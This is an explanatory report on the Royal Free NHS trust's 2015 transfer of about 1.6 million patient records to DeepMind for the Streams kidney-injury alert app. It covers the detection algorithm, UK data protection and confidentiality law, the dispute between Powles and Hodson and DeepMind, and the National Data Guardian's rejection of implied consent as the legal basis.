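# The Royal Free and DeepMind Streams case and its lessons for AI in public health services

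## Streams and the rules on patient records in 2015

Streams was a smartphone app that warned hospital clinicians when a patient's blood tests pointed to acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, built it with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, the National Health Service body that runs the Royal Free, Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals. From late 2015 the trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, each with a name, number or other detail that identified the patient. In *Prismall v Google* (2024), the Court of Appeal noted that none of these patients knew of the transfer at the time and that nobody sought their consent. Before that judgment, the official who advises on confidential health information in England had rejected the trust's legal justification, the data protection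 regulator had found breaches of the law, and the High Court had thrown out a damages claim for the patients. People still cite the case because it raised the question of whether rules meant for clinicians who share notes about a patient in their care can also cover a technology company that holds the records of a whole hospital population.

### How Streams raised an alert

Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. When they fail, creatinine builds up, and a routine blood test shows the rise. Acute kidney injury (AKI) usually accompanies another problem, such as sepsis, dehydration or a drug that harms the kidneys, and it often causes no symptoms of its own, so doctors miss it. In a June 2014 patient safety alert, NHS England (2014), the body that oversees the health service in England, linked AKI to one in five emergency admissions and to 100,000 hospital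 deaths, and cited an estimate that a quarter to a third of cases were preventable. The UK Kidney Association (2025) puts deaths at about 80,000 a year across the United Kingdom, and others have put them at 40,000. The count depends on how many deaths analysts attribute to AKI, since patients usually have other illnesses too.

The 2014 alert directed every hospital trust with a laboratory to install the same detection algorithm by 9 March 2015. Some hospitals already had their own, and in answers to common questions about the alert, NHS England (2014) explained that a patient flagged by one hospital's system might be missed by another's. Biochemists, kidney specialists and laboratory software suppliers had developed the common algorithm in 2013 from an international classification of AKI.

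The algorithm divides the patient's current creatinine by a baseline from the same patient's earlier results:

ratio = current creatinine ÷ baseline creatinine

There are two possible baselines. One is the lowest result of the past seven days, and the other is the median of all results from 8 to 365 days ago. Where a patient has both, the software works out both ratios and uses the higher, as the UK Renal Registry (2016) explains in its guidance to laboratories. The thresholds for adults, as Sawhney, Fluck and colleagues (2015), in *Acute kidney injury*, set them out, are these (creatinine is in micromoles per litre, µmol/L):

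| AKI stage | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ratio of at least 1.5 but below 2, or a rise of more than 26 µmol/L within 48 hours |
| 2 | Ratio of at least 2 but below 3 |
| 3 | Ratio of at least 3, or a ratio of at least 1.5 with a current creatinine above 354 µmol/L |

Suppose a woman comes to the emergency department with a creatinine of 168. Earlier in the past year she had results of 76, 80 and 92, with a median of 80, and a test three days ago gave 105. The seven-day ratio is 168 ÷ 105 = 1.6, and the one-year ratio is 168 ÷ 80 = 2.1. The software uses the higher ratio and reports stage 2. With the recent test alone it would have reported stage 1. If her creatinine reaches 248 the next day, the ratio becomes 248 ÷ 80 = 3.1 and she moves to stage 3. The 48-hour rule picks up smaller, faster changes, so a rise from 100 to 130 overnight counts as stage 1 even though the ratio is only 1.3. If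 a patient has no result from the past year, the software cannot calculate a ratio and can only mark a high creatinine as abnormal.

This is a fixed decision tree. It does not use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. Specialists chose every threshold in advance, the same results always give the same stage, and anyone can check the answer with a calculator. DeepMind was famous for machine learning, and it and the trust had separate plans for machine-learning research, but the Streams alerts used none.

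The algorithm misses some cases of AKI and raises some false alarms. Sawhney and colleagues ran it on blood tests taken in north-east Scotland in 2003, and it flagged 300 of the 329 patients (91.2%) whose hospital records carried a diagnosis code for AKI. It flagged 4,373 patients in all. Most of them had no such code, but hospitals recorded only some of the genuine cases, so the number of flagged patients without a code does not measure false alarms. Known sources of false alarms include dialysis patients and a falsely low baseline from blood drawn from an arm with a drip in it.

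The national guidance, *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* (Hill and Selby, 2014), separated detecting a change in creatinine from communicating the result to a clinician, and left the second step to each hospital. Streams mainly addressed that second step. *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017) reports that non-specialists at the Royal Free had normally looked through results in batches at the end of the day, sometimes hours after the laboratory released them. Streams instead applied the national algorithm to each creatinine result as it arrived and sent a notification to the iPhones of a small team of kidney specialists and critical care nurses. Beside the alert it showed a graph of past creatinine, other blood results and the patient's medical history.

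The app used so much data because of that display. The algorithm itself needs only one year of creatinine results and their dates. Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, defended the wider set of data in a July 2016 letter, the Royal Free Hospital's *Request for information* (2016). He argued that clinicians assessing a patient with AKI also look at older blood tests, earlier episodes and events such as a kidney transplant, and that leaving these out would risk avoidable harm. This argument is reasonable for patients who have an alert, but much weaker for the many people in the records who would never have one.

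Later evidence on the app's benefit is mixed. Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, compared emergency patients at the Royal Free before and after the app and its specialist response team came into use. The share of acute kidney injury cases that staff missed fell from 12.4% to 3.3%. The researchers, some of whom worked for DeepMind or the trust, found no step change in how many patients recovered kidney function, and no clear advantage over Barnet Hospital, which did not have the app. They could not separate the app's effect from the team's.

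### The Data Protection Act 1998

A transfer of patient records had to satisfy two bodies of law. The first was the Data Protection Act 1998, which covered personal data about living people. Data counted as personal if they identified someone directly or in combination with other information that the holder had or was likely to get. Records with names and numbers removed or replaced (de-identified or pseudonymised records) could therefore still fall under the Act.

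The Act divided those who handle data into two roles. In the words of the Act, a data controller is whoever "determines the purposes for which and the manner in which" data are processed, alone or with others. A data processor is anyone, other than the controller's own employee, who processes data on the controller's behalf. Only the controller owed the duty to comply with the Act's eight principles, so the choice of label decided who would answer for a breach. Four of the principles matter most here:

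- Principle One: the controller must process data fairly and lawfully, and must meet at least one listed condition, or two for sensitive data such as health records.
- Principle Three: the data must be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for their purpose, a rule now better known as data minimisation.
- Principle Six: the controller must respect the rights that the Act gives to the people in the data.
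- Principle Seven: the controller must take appropriate technical and organisational measures against unauthorised use, loss or damage.

Schedule 1 of the Act sets out what these principles required. Under Principle One, processing was fair only if the controller made sure, as far as practicable, that people could learn who controlled their data and what it would be used for. A controller broke Principle Six only by mishandling a person's request or objection, such as a request to see a record or a demand to stop processing that caused distress. Patients who did not know that a company held their records had little reason to make such a request or objection. Under Principle Seven, a controller that used a processor needed a written contract requiring the processor to act only on the controller's instructions.

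A contract alone could not settle each party's legal role. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, stressed that the legal test depends on what each party actually does, and gave an example from the regulator's guidance. A car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company is more than a processor because it uses its own secret methods to decide which data to collect and how to analyse them. The trust and DeepMind maintained that DeepMind was a processor, but Powles and Hodson thought it arguable that DeepMind was a joint controller.

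The Act did not always require consent for the use of health data. Powles and Hodson explain that a controller could process the data without it if this was necessary for medical purposes and was done by a health professional or someone with an equivalent duty of confidentiality. Medical purposes included research and the management of health services. But Principle One also required the processing to be lawful in general, so the second body of law applied too.

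### The duty of confidence

The duty of confidence obliges anyone who receives private information in confidence, as a doctor does from a patient, not to use or disclose it without authority. It comes from the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions. A disclosure can be lawful if the patient consents, if a statute requires or permits it, or if a strong enough public interest outweighs the patient's privacy. The duty is separate from data protection law, so a hospital could satisfy a condition in the Data Protection Act 1998 and still breach its duty of confidence.

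Hospitals could not work if staff had to ask permission for each exchange of notes, so the NHS relies on implied consent. A patient who accepts an operation also accepts, without being asked, that the surgeon will pass the notes to the nurse on the recovery ward. Implied consent covers only direct care, meaning activity that directly contributes to the diagnosis, care and treatment of an individual. To share identifiable records for anything else, such as research or planning, a hospital needed explicit consent or another legal basis.

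The working rules came from two reviews led by Dame Fiona Caldicott, a psychiatrist. The first, in 1997, gave the NHS six principles. Staff should justify each purpose for which they use identifiable information, use it only when necessary, use the minimum, and give access only to people who need to know. Everyone with access should understand their responsibilities, and every use should comply with the law. The second review, in 2013, responded to concern that nervous staff were withholding information from colleagues who needed it. It added a seventh principle, that the duty to share can matter as much as the duty to protect confidentiality. It also made implied consent depend on a legitimate relationship between the patient and the professionals providing care. The principles were guidance rather than statute, but NHS bodies had to show that they followed them.

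DeepMind fitted this scheme badly. Powles and Hodson found no direct analogy in the Caldicott guidance for a software company that holds the records of every patient in a trust. They accepted implied consent for patients whom clinicians were monitoring for AKI. For everyone else, they argued, the trust had at most a possible future need, and that reasoning would let DeepMind hold the records of every patient in the country. However, an alert system has to process results before anyone knows which patients are ill. That supports a live feed of blood tests from people in hospital, but it is a much weaker reason for holding the records of people who had gone home years before.

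Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows the use of confidential patient information without consent for set medical purposes, in cases where direct care does not apply and consent is impractical. An independent panel, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, reviews applications and advises the Health Research Authority on research and the Secretary of State for Health on other uses. Section 251 support lifts the duty of confidence, but data protection law still applies. The AKI programme used this route. Laboratories send the names, addresses and results of patients with alerts to the UK Renal Registry, which may hold them without individual consent. The Royal Free did not apply for section 251 support. Powles and Hodson thought an application could have legitimised much of the project, though they doubted that storing and formatting a whole trust's records fitted any of the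 listed purposes.

### Who could enforce the rules

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had the strongest powers in 2015. It could demand information, order a controller to change its practices and, since February of that year, audit an NHS body without its agreement. It could also impose a fine of up to £500,000, according to its *Guidance about the issue of monetary penalties* (2010). Section 55A of the Act allowed fines only for serious breaches of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress, where the controller had acted deliberately or ignored a risk it knew or should have known about. The ICO could fine only controllers, so if DeepMind was a processor, any fine would fall on the hospital trust.

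The government created the post of National Data Guardian (NDG) in November 2014 and appointed Caldicott to it. The post carried no legal powers. The NDG could question an NHS body, advise it and publish an opinion on whether a use of records counted as direct care, but could not order anyone to stop.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulated the safety of the product. Software that helps clinicians detect or monitor disease can be a medical device, and the MHRA could act against a manufacturer whose device broke the rules. Streams was a Class I device, the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers assess their own products and then register them. DeepMind registered it on 30 August 2016. Neither the ICO nor the NDG had to approve a transfer of patient records in advance. Powles and Hodson found that the trust and DeepMind had approached neither the ICO nor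 the MHRA before the records moved.

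## 2015 to 2016: The agreement and the transfer of records

Before DeepMind was involved, University College London (UCL) ran a project to detect acute kidney injury (AKI) earlier, and the Royal Free trust sent it patient data over a secure feed. When the project ended in 2015, the trust and UCL asked DeepMind to produce a new system with a similar purpose. The fullest account of the next steps is in the High Court's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), which dismissed the patients' damages claim. It relies heavily on witness statements by Cían Hughes, a doctor who had worked on the UCL project and then played a central role in developing Streams. The judge left most factual disputes open and decided the claim without a trial, so no lawyer cross-examined Hughes on this evidence.

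### A contract wider than the app

On or about 29 September 2015, the trust signed an Information Sharing Agreement with Google UK Limited. Subir Mondal, the trust's head of information governance, signed for the hospital. According to medConfidential (2016), which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, DeepMind's co-founder and head of applied AI, Mustafa Suleyman, signed for Google UK.

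In the agreement's purpose clause, the parties described Patient Rescue, a "proof of concept" platform that would offer "Analytics as a Service" to NHS hospital trusts. It would provide safety alerts for AKI, which became Streams, and real-time analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". That wording would have allowed DeepMind to build tools for almost any illness. Powles and Hodson found no other statement of purpose in the agreement and no limit on the use of artificial intelligence on the records.

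Other terms were stricter. The Royal Free stayed the data controller, and DeepMind could process the records only on the Royal Free's instructions. Google UK could anonymise records for research that had formal ethics approval, and it had to pseudonymise any records it processed for purposes other than direct care. At the project's planned end on 29 September 2017, it had to return all identifiable data and destroy whatever remained. The parties replaced the agreement early, and the National Data Guardian (2017) lists a termination letter dated 10 November 2016.

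Powles and Hodson report that the parties had agreed to share historical information only "to aid service evaluation and audit on the AKI product". This term is hard to reconcile with the medical director's later defence of the wide set of data as necessary for treating patients.

### What moved

Carelink, which operated the trust's secure feed to UCL, switched it to DeepMind in October 2015. The trust thought this would be more efficient than closing the feed and building a new one. According to the High Court, the trust also sent a one-off batch of older records that month. But Powles and Hodson, citing the trust's answer to a freedom of information request, date the start of the flow to 18 November.

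The live feed consisted of messages in HL7 (Health Level Seven), an international standard for exchanging electronic health records. The trust's systems generated a message each time something happened to a patient, from admission to discharge. The agreement covered four kinds and left out many others:

| Message | What it reported |
|---|---|
| ADT | The hospital admitted, discharged or transferred a patient |
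| ORM | A clinician ordered a test, such as a blood test or an X-ray |
| ORR | Someone acknowledged the order |
| ORU | A test or observation had a result (in this agreement, pathology and radiology) |

Any of these messages could include the patient's name, date of birth, address, contact details, sex and ethnic origin, though many included only some of these. Messages about orders and results usually included details of the test, and some also included free-text notes by clinicians or other staff. A hospital can leave out a whole category of message, but it is difficult to limit the personal data in free text because a note may contain anything about the patient.

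The agreement also covered Hospital Episode Statistics, which record past diagnoses and procedures as codes. Clinical coders produce the codes from the paper notes, and each entry in this set held only the codes and a patient number. The data also included people whose GPs had sent blood samples to the Royal Free for testing, because the trust kept those results with its own biochemistry data. Nobody has established how many people this involved, but some may never have been patients at any of the three hospitals.

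The parties had agreed on five years of history, but the trust sent four at most, because much of the older data was of poor quality or in the wrong format. The Royal Free Hospital in Hampstead supplied up to four years of blood results and other records such as radiology reports. Chase Farm, which had joined the trust only in 2014, supplied one year of laboratory data and almost nothing else. The batch did not include lists of patients on dialysis, which would have prevented some false alerts, but the trust began to supply them later.

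The commonly cited figure of 1.6 million patients comes from the Information Commissioner's correspondence with the trust. Google and DeepMind did not dispute it in court, but both sides accepted that they could not calculate the number precisely. Press reports in 2016, including one by MedCity News (2016), gave 1.6 million as the number of patients the three hospitals saw in a single year, which makes it an odd total for records that went back several years.

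DeepMind stored the records on its own servers, in locked cages rented in a high-security data centre in the United Kingdom. The records arrived through an encrypted connection over the NHS's own network. According to Hughes, only a few DeepMind staff could reach the servers, and the company kept the records apart from its other data. DeepMind's software then converted the records into a format that Streams could display, without anyone reading them. This suggests that DeepMind took security seriously, but most criticism of the deal concerned whether the company should have held the records at all.

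The trust transferred the records about sixteen months before clinicians began to use Streams in February 2017. DeepMind designed and built the app between July and November 2015 with synthetic data (records of invented patients). Hughes says that DeepMind never meant to use the real records immediately and that it expected Streams to go live much sooner than it did. Hughes estimates that the real records of only 200 to 300 patients were opened for testing before the app went live. The wish to reuse an existing link explains why the live feed started early, but not the early transfer of the historical batch, which the trust could have sent when the app was ready. The patients' representative in court also did not accept the explanation for the early transfer.

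### What patients heard

The trust told patients nothing about the transfer, and both sides in the High Court agreed that patients had no opportunity to opt out.

Checks inside the health service were limited or late. Before the transfer, DeepMind filled in the "information governance toolkit", a self-assessment form on computer security. NHS Digital, which ran the form, reviewed the answers in December 2015, after the records had moved, and looked only at security. The trust began its privacy impact assessment, a written study of a project's privacy risks, on 8 October 2015, more than a week after it signed the agreement. Powles and Hodson found that the assessment left out the historical records and the patients who would never have the relevant blood test. medConfidential (2017) adds that DeepMind indicated it had not read the assessment. The trust's only record of a review by its Caldicott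 Guardian, the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality in an NHS body, dates from months after the signing, and the review was apparently a response to public criticism.

Informing patients on this scale was possible. Powles and Hodson point to Connecting Care, a system that hospitals around Bristol used to share records in 2015. Its organisers posted information to everyone in the area, explaining which organisations were involved and the reasons for using the data, and people could opt out. Connecting Care also relied on implied consent, so the Royal Free could have sent a similar letter without changing its legal argument. The Royal Free publicised an opt-out only in May 2016, after the press had reported the deal.

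### Plans beyond Streams

On 27 October 2015, in the same month as the transfer, Google and DeepMind applied to an NHS research ethics committee for approval of a machine-learning study. They wrote that the national AKI algorithm could miss cases, misjudge their severity and flag people who did not have AKI, and that they thought they could build a better system. The committee approved the study on 10 November. The Health Research Authority's *Using machine learning to improve prediction of AKI & deterioration* lists Google DeepMind as the sponsor and the study's length as two years. The study's full title included "general patient deterioration", so its scope went beyond kidneys.

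The approval did not by itself let DeepMind train models on Royal Free records. Each hospital taking part in a study needs its own approval, and Powles and Hodson found that the trust had none a year later. DeepMind said, in a remark that medConfidential quotes, that it and the trust would also need a research collaboration agreement. The companies had promised in the application to anonymise or pseudonymise any patient data before use.

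The second document is a five-year memorandum of understanding that DeepMind and the trust signed on 28 January 2016. It had no legal force, and each project under it was to have its own agreement. The parties wanted a "wide-ranging collaborative relationship", with the trust as an "Anchor Partner" and a main site for developing future products. Powles and Hodson list the ideas in it:

- predicting a patient's risk of deterioration, death or readmission
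- managing beds and staff tasks
- deploying junior doctors and giving them a private messaging service
- reading cardiotocography traces, which record a baby's heartbeat during labour

The trust expected "reputational gain" from the alliance. In Powles and Hodson's reading, DeepMind wanted a place to test its products, advice on what to build and, above all, data for machine-learning research.

DeepMind argued in court that it had considered a wider project but pursued only the AKI alerts, and that it processed Royal Free records only for Streams. On this account, the ethics approval was for the abandoned Patient Rescue project. The patients' representative could not disprove this, but his lawyer pointed out that DeepMind had not explained when or why it dropped the project. On 1 July 2016 the trust wrote to the National Data Guardian in terms that, by the High Court's summary, still suggested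 plans for broader research. Four days later Suleyman told a conference that DeepMind had had "some success" with the Royal Free in starting to think about how to combine records from many hospital databases.

All of this is evidence of intent, but it does not show that DeepMind trained a model on the identifiable records, and Powles and Hodson have never alleged that it did. The wider plans matter because the trust handed over the records under a contract that allowed for those plans. In the Court of Appeal, Sharp and colleagues treated the contract as entitling DeepMind to use the data for purposes wider than direct patient care, whatever it then did.

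### The disclosure in New Scientist

DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016. It presented the app as a tool for managing AKI that used no artificial intelligence for the moment. It also named nine public figures as unpaid reviewers of its health work. medConfidential found no evidence that anyone mentioned the bulk transfer of historical records at the time.

New Scientist obtained the agreement through a freedom of information request, and on 29 April 2016 its reporter Hal Hodson revealed how much data it covered. The trust replied that it shared the records "for the purpose of direct clinical care only". Silicon UK's *Agreement Gives Google DeepMind Access To Sensitive NHS Data* reported that Google said it took everyone's records because there was no separate dataset for kidney patients.

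Some of the early answers were wrong or misleading. KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent, pointed out that the trust first said DeepMind would receive no patient-identifiable data and later corrected itself. A Google spokesperson told MedCity News that DeepMind had made "all this public" two months earlier, and that Patient Rescue was just an old name for Streams. But Google and DeepMind later gave evidence in court that Patient Rescue was a wider project, which they had abandoned. The wording of the agreement supports this later account.

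The trust also called the deal routine. In eve.gd's *On neural networks and health data privacy* (2016), a Royal Free patient complaining to the trust quoted its spokesperson as saying that the arrangement was the same as 1,500 other agreements with outside organisations that processed NHS data. Powles and Hodson report that about 1,500 outside organisations had completed the security self-assessment. If the spokesperson had that number in mind, it shows only that many organisations had filled in the same form, not that any of them held comparable records on comparable terms.

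In June 2016 New Scientist also reported the memorandum of understanding, again after a freedom of information request. Patients and outside experts therefore learned of both documents from a journalist, months after the parties had signed them.

### Powles and Hodson against DeepMind

In March 2017 Hodson, by then at *The Economist*, and Julia Powles, a legal scholar at Cambridge, published a paper on the deal. Their main criticism was that the records went far beyond what the stated purpose needed. The trust said AKI affected more than one in six in-patients, so they estimated that as many as five in six patients in the dataset would never need the app's help, though they called the quantity very unclear. The dataset also included people who had died. They proposed that DeepMind receive a patient's history only after the patient had the blood test that begins AKI detection.

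Powles and Hodson also contrasted the deal with DeepMind's later agreements with two other London hospital trusts, for research on eye scans at Moorfields and on head and neck cancer scans at University College London Hospitals. In those projects, the hospitals anonymised the scans before sharing them, DeepMind sought research approval before starting work, and the partners said how much data would be shared. But Powles and Hodson thought that even those agreements did not settle what the public would get in return, since DeepMind would keep the algorithms it trained on NHS data.

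DeepMind and the trust replied at once with a joint statement, quoted in ITPro's *NHS and DeepMind data deal was "inexcusable", say academics*. They said the paper "completely misrepresents" how the NHS uses technology, because every trust in the country uses IT systems to show clinicians current and past patient information under the same rules. On 15 May 2017 DeepMind's health team, including Hughes, sent the journal a complaint alleging 37 factual errors and ten breaches of its guidelines for authors. The journal's editor, Kun (2018), printed the complaint in full in *Editorial DeepMind* and rejected the part about guidelines, which he regarded as flexible. Powles and Hodson (2018) answered all 47 points in the same issue, in *Response to DeepMind*. Many of the points repeat one another, and most of the alleged factual errors are disagreements about law or interpretation.

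**Whether the app needed everyone's records.** DeepMind argued that a hospital cannot predict who will come back or who will develop AKI. A fit 25-year-old can develop it after appendicitis, and an old fracture can matter to a later diagnosis. DeepMind pointed out that hospital record systems keep past data for this reason, and that many GP surgeries keep theirs on a company's servers. It rejected a narrower design as clinically unsafe and said that the trust's kidney specialists had told it to process five years of history for all patients. Powles and Hodson replied that Streams was an alert app at the time and became a wider record viewer only under the contract of November 2016. They said that a hospital should hold its patients' full history and pass it on only when a clinical need arises.

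AKI is hard to predict, so the app needed quick access to a returning patient's history. But DeepMind did not explain in its letter why fetching that history on demand would be unsafe, and Powles and Hodson did not show that the trust's systems could have supplied it fast enough. The trust later weakened its own case for sharing several years of history by asking DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014.

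Powles and Hodson had described a project "about developing software using patient data". DeepMind objected that it had developed the software with synthetic data. Powles and Hodson replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and asked why DeepMind held everyone's records from 2015 if it didn't need real records to build the app and needed only a small sample to test it. The trust said the records were for testing. In *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data* (2020), Taylor and Wilson had to correct an earlier article in which they had written that the sharing was for "development and testing", because the trust maintained that its sole purpose was clinical safety testing.

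DeepMind replied to its critics that a direct care relationship exists between a patient and a clinician, so a software supplier acting for the hospital does not need one of its own. This is a reasonable account of how suppliers normally work, but the trust still had to show that its clinicians were caring for each of the 1.6 million people when it shared their records. Powles and Hodson said they would have accepted a comparison with ordinary laboratory systems if DeepMind had processed only creatinine tests.

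**Consent and notice.** DeepMind wrote that hospitals do not need consent for routine clinical software and could not practically obtain it on this scale. It gave no reason for failing to inform patients, although informing them is a separate and easier step.

In their paper, Powles and Hodson found almost no legal backing for DeepMind's public promise never to link the records to Google accounts. DeepMind pointed to terms that limited access to staff appointed by DeepMind or Google UK, kept the data inside the European Economic Area and allowed its use only on the trust's instructions. Powles and Hodson wanted an explicit ban. DeepMind said that the replacement contract restricted combining the data with other data, which suggests that the parties themselves thought the original terms could be improved.

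DeepMind was right about one regulatory fact. Powles and Hodson had written that it should have registered Streams with the MHRA before live tests began in December 2015, but in May 2017 the MHRA confirmed that it had not required this. In emails from the same release of documents, a DeepMind clinician argued that Streams was not a medical device at all, and an MHRA official disagreed. DeepMind then registered it. Powles and Hodson also conceded that they could have chosen a better word than "expertise" when they wrote that DeepMind had none in health. The company had hired doctors, though it had never before supplied software to hospitals.

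**Controller or processor.** DeepMind listed seven decisions that the Information Commissioner's guidance reserves for a data controller, including which data to collect, for what purpose and for how long. It said that the trust alone had made all seven, and that DeepMind had chosen only technical means such as IT systems and storage. To test this, Powles and Hodson sent the trust a freedom of information request for the instructions it had given DeepMind. In August 2017 the trust replied with only the 2015 agreement.

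## 2016 to 2017: The National Data Guardian on consent

On 12 May 2016, less than two weeks after the New Scientist article, Dame Fiona Caldicott wrote to the Royal Free's chief executive, David Sloman. As National Data Guardian (NDG), she advised the government on patient confidentiality. In her letter, *Google DeepMind* (Caldicott, 2016), she invited the trust and the company to explain the project to her advisory panel on 26 May. She knew that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had already contacted the trust, and she did not want to interfere with its enquiries.

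The meeting was short, so on 13 June Caldicott sent the trust a written list of what she thought the meeting had established. *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel* (Caldicott, 2016) set out eleven points for the trust to confirm or correct. It also asked why the trust seemed to have used a contract between two data controllers, whether it had shared a proportionate amount of data, and whether the developers were working within a clinical safety framework that recorded hazards.

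### The trust's defence of July 2016

Stephen Powis, the medical director, answered on 1 July after working on the replies with DeepMind. He argued that Streams was direct care because clinicians would use it at or near the bedside for the patients they were treating. Its purpose would stay the same even as those patients changed from day to day. He contrasted this with tools that search a whole population's records for research or to find trends.

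Powis wrote that DeepMind was only a data processor. The trust and DeepMind had drafted their agreement together, and he said it met the legal requirements for a contract with a processor, including that the processor act only on the trust's instructions.

He also called the transfer necessary and proportionate. In his view, Streams needed its own store of data because existing NHS systems could not have given clinicians the same functions. He said some records would inevitably go unused, but the app would show clinicians only the details relevant to the patient in their care. In the same letter, he argued that leaving out older records would risk avoidable harm, but only "once Streams is fully deployed", which it was not in July 2016.

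Caldicott had understood that a limited number of clinicians were already using the app in a pilot, but Powis wrote that Streams was not in use. The trust had only tested a prototype, on 14 to 16 December 2015, 6 to 12 February 2016 and 9 to 11 May 2016, a total of thirteen days. The testers checked the wireless connection, how easy the app was to use, and whether it showed the same details as the hospital's own systems. Nobody would rely on it for patient care until the safety checks were complete. Powis probably meant this to reassure her, but it became the main reason she rejected the trust's legal basis.

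Caldicott had thought that GP data might be added to the dataset in the future, but Powis told her that GP blood results were already in it. He also confirmed her understanding that the contract barred DeepMind from using the data for research or other secondary purposes, although the contract allowed Google UK to anonymise records for research that had ethics approval.

### The definition of direct care

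DeepMind's unpaid reviewers were unsure whether the project counted as direct care. On 6 July one of them, Julian Huppert, wrote to Caldicott on their behalf. They thought the definition of direct care left an "unhelpful grey area", because DeepMind was storing data on many patients to have a baseline for any who returned. Huppert suggested a third category between direct and indirect care, with stronger safeguards such as logs of who had opened the data and a duty to notify patients.

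Caldicott replied on 29 July that she had heard no evidence during her latest review that the definition needed changing. She referred Huppert to the version in her 2013 review, which covers the prevention, investigation and treatment of illness "of an identified individual". It also covers assuring the safety and quality of care through local audit and the management of incidents, but does not mention testing software. An alert about a patient on a ward fits this definition easily, but a store of records about people who may never come back does not, because nobody is using those records to treat a particular person.

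On 26 August she sent a copy of this exchange to the Royal Free Hospital and explained that her panel would discuss the trust's answers on 19 September.

### The findings of October 2016

After that meeting, and before writing to the trust, Caldicott wrote to Elizabeth Denham, the new Information Commissioner, on 12 October. She set out the panel's concerns and asked whether sending them to the trust would disrupt the ICO's investigation. The same day, Caldicott sent a nearly identical letter to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

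The National Data Guardian set out her findings most fully in her letter to Denham, *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016). Her first finding was that implied consent for direct care was not an appropriate legal basis, because the trust's own account showed that clinicians had not yet used Streams to provide care.

The second was that the trust had made too little effort to inform patients or let them object. Its website said that it shared information with other organisations, some of them outside the NHS, but did not name DeepMind. When Caldicott raised this in June, DeepMind had already held the records for more than half a year. Powis answered that the trust was looking into how best to tell patients about the agreement.

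The panel also disagreed with the trust about the contract. Despite Powis's assurance, it found that some terms belonged in an agreement between two controllers, so the contract lacked some of the controls it needed. This finding covered only the contract, and the panel did not decide what role DeepMind had played in practice, whereas Powles and Hodson argued that the company may have been a joint controller.

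The GP blood results raised a separate problem because the published agreement did not cover them and Caldicott regarded the GPs as the controllers of that data. She planned to ask whether the trust had made agreements with the GPs. The trust had a clinical reason to include the results, since a GP blood test may be the only baseline for a patient who later arrives in an emergency. But that did not establish that the hospital had the authority to pass them on.

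The panel thought the trust should have carried out a privacy impact assessment at the start, which would have helped it find and reduce many of the problems. The trust had begun one in October 2015, but only after signing the agreement. Caldicott also considered Streams a medical device and wanted the trust not to use it until DeepMind met the MHRA's requirements. DeepMind had registered the app on 30 August, but she understood that the company was still working towards compliance.

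She wanted the trust to resolve all these issues before going any further. She also proposed to suggest that it consider retrieving the records from DeepMind and that it suspend any monthly updates, as it was not using the app. These steps would have done more for the patients than any of her other proposals. They would have interrupted testing but done little harm to patient care.

Caldicott could not order any of this. She told Denham that her role did not yet have a statutory basis, and that the government planned to give her a formal power to advise but had not yet done so. She felt able to share her views because the trust and DeepMind had been willing to answer her questions.

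### The letters of November and December 2016

On 25 November Powis wrote to Caldicott about a new five-year agreement with DeepMind, which replaced the original. The Royal Free Hospital had put up posters and was producing leaflets, banners and a short animated film to explain how it used patient data. Powis enclosed a new privacy impact assessment for Streams, dated 17 November. The new contracts were dated 10 November, so the trust had again completed its assessment after signing.

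Caldicott gave her view to the trust on 16 December, in the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016). She wrote that work to develop new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will be used for it. Implied consent was valid only if the sharing matched people's reasonable expectations within a legitimate relationship, and she did not believe that it did here.

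This letter was much shorter than the October list and did not mention the GP results, the contract terms or retrieving the data. Denham had asked that the ICO lead on the case, and Caldicott had agreed to advise it on confidentiality and implied consent. She told Powis that she would publish a short statement and asked him to respond by 11 January.

Powis (2016) replied on 22 December, objecting mainly to the suggestion that the trust had used identifiable data to develop Streams. He wrote that the trust had used the data only to test the app in a live environment before deployment, and he apologised if earlier letters had not made this clear. He asked for a meeting to clear up any misunderstanding before Caldicott said anything in public.

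Powis had a point, since DeepMind had built the app with invented patients and Caldicott had written in her December letter only about developing technology. But the trust had itself made the difference between testing and development unclear. In his July letter, Powis had written that the tests focused on "refining the design and functionality of the application", which sounds like development.

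### The letter of 20 February 2017

According to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind and the Royal Free* (2017), the discussion continued with a written submission on 20 January 2017, a meeting with the panel on 24 January and a further message on 15 February. The report takes these dates from Caldicott's next letter. Caldicott wrote to Powis again on 20 February. She now accepted that the purpose had been testing, but she reached the same conclusion.

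IT Pro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS* quotes the main passage. Together with her earlier letters, it gives the following argument:

1. A hospital can rely on implied consent to share identifiable records only for direct care, and only if patients would reasonably expect the sharing.
2. When the trust gave DeepMind the records, Streams was still under test, so clinicians could not rely on it to care for anyone.
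3. The purpose of the transfer was therefore to test the app, and any contribution to direct care was "limited and secondary".
4. Patients would not reasonably have expected the trust to share their records for this purpose.
5. Implied consent therefore did not cover the transfer.

The trust disagreed with the third step. It regarded the tests as part of bringing a clinical tool into use, and so as part of the care that the tool would provide. Caldicott judged the transfer by what DeepMind could do with the records when it received them. Her reading is more convincing, because nearly all medical research and product development ultimately aims at better treatment. If that aim were enough, a hospital could call almost any project direct care, and the limit on implied consent would mean very little.

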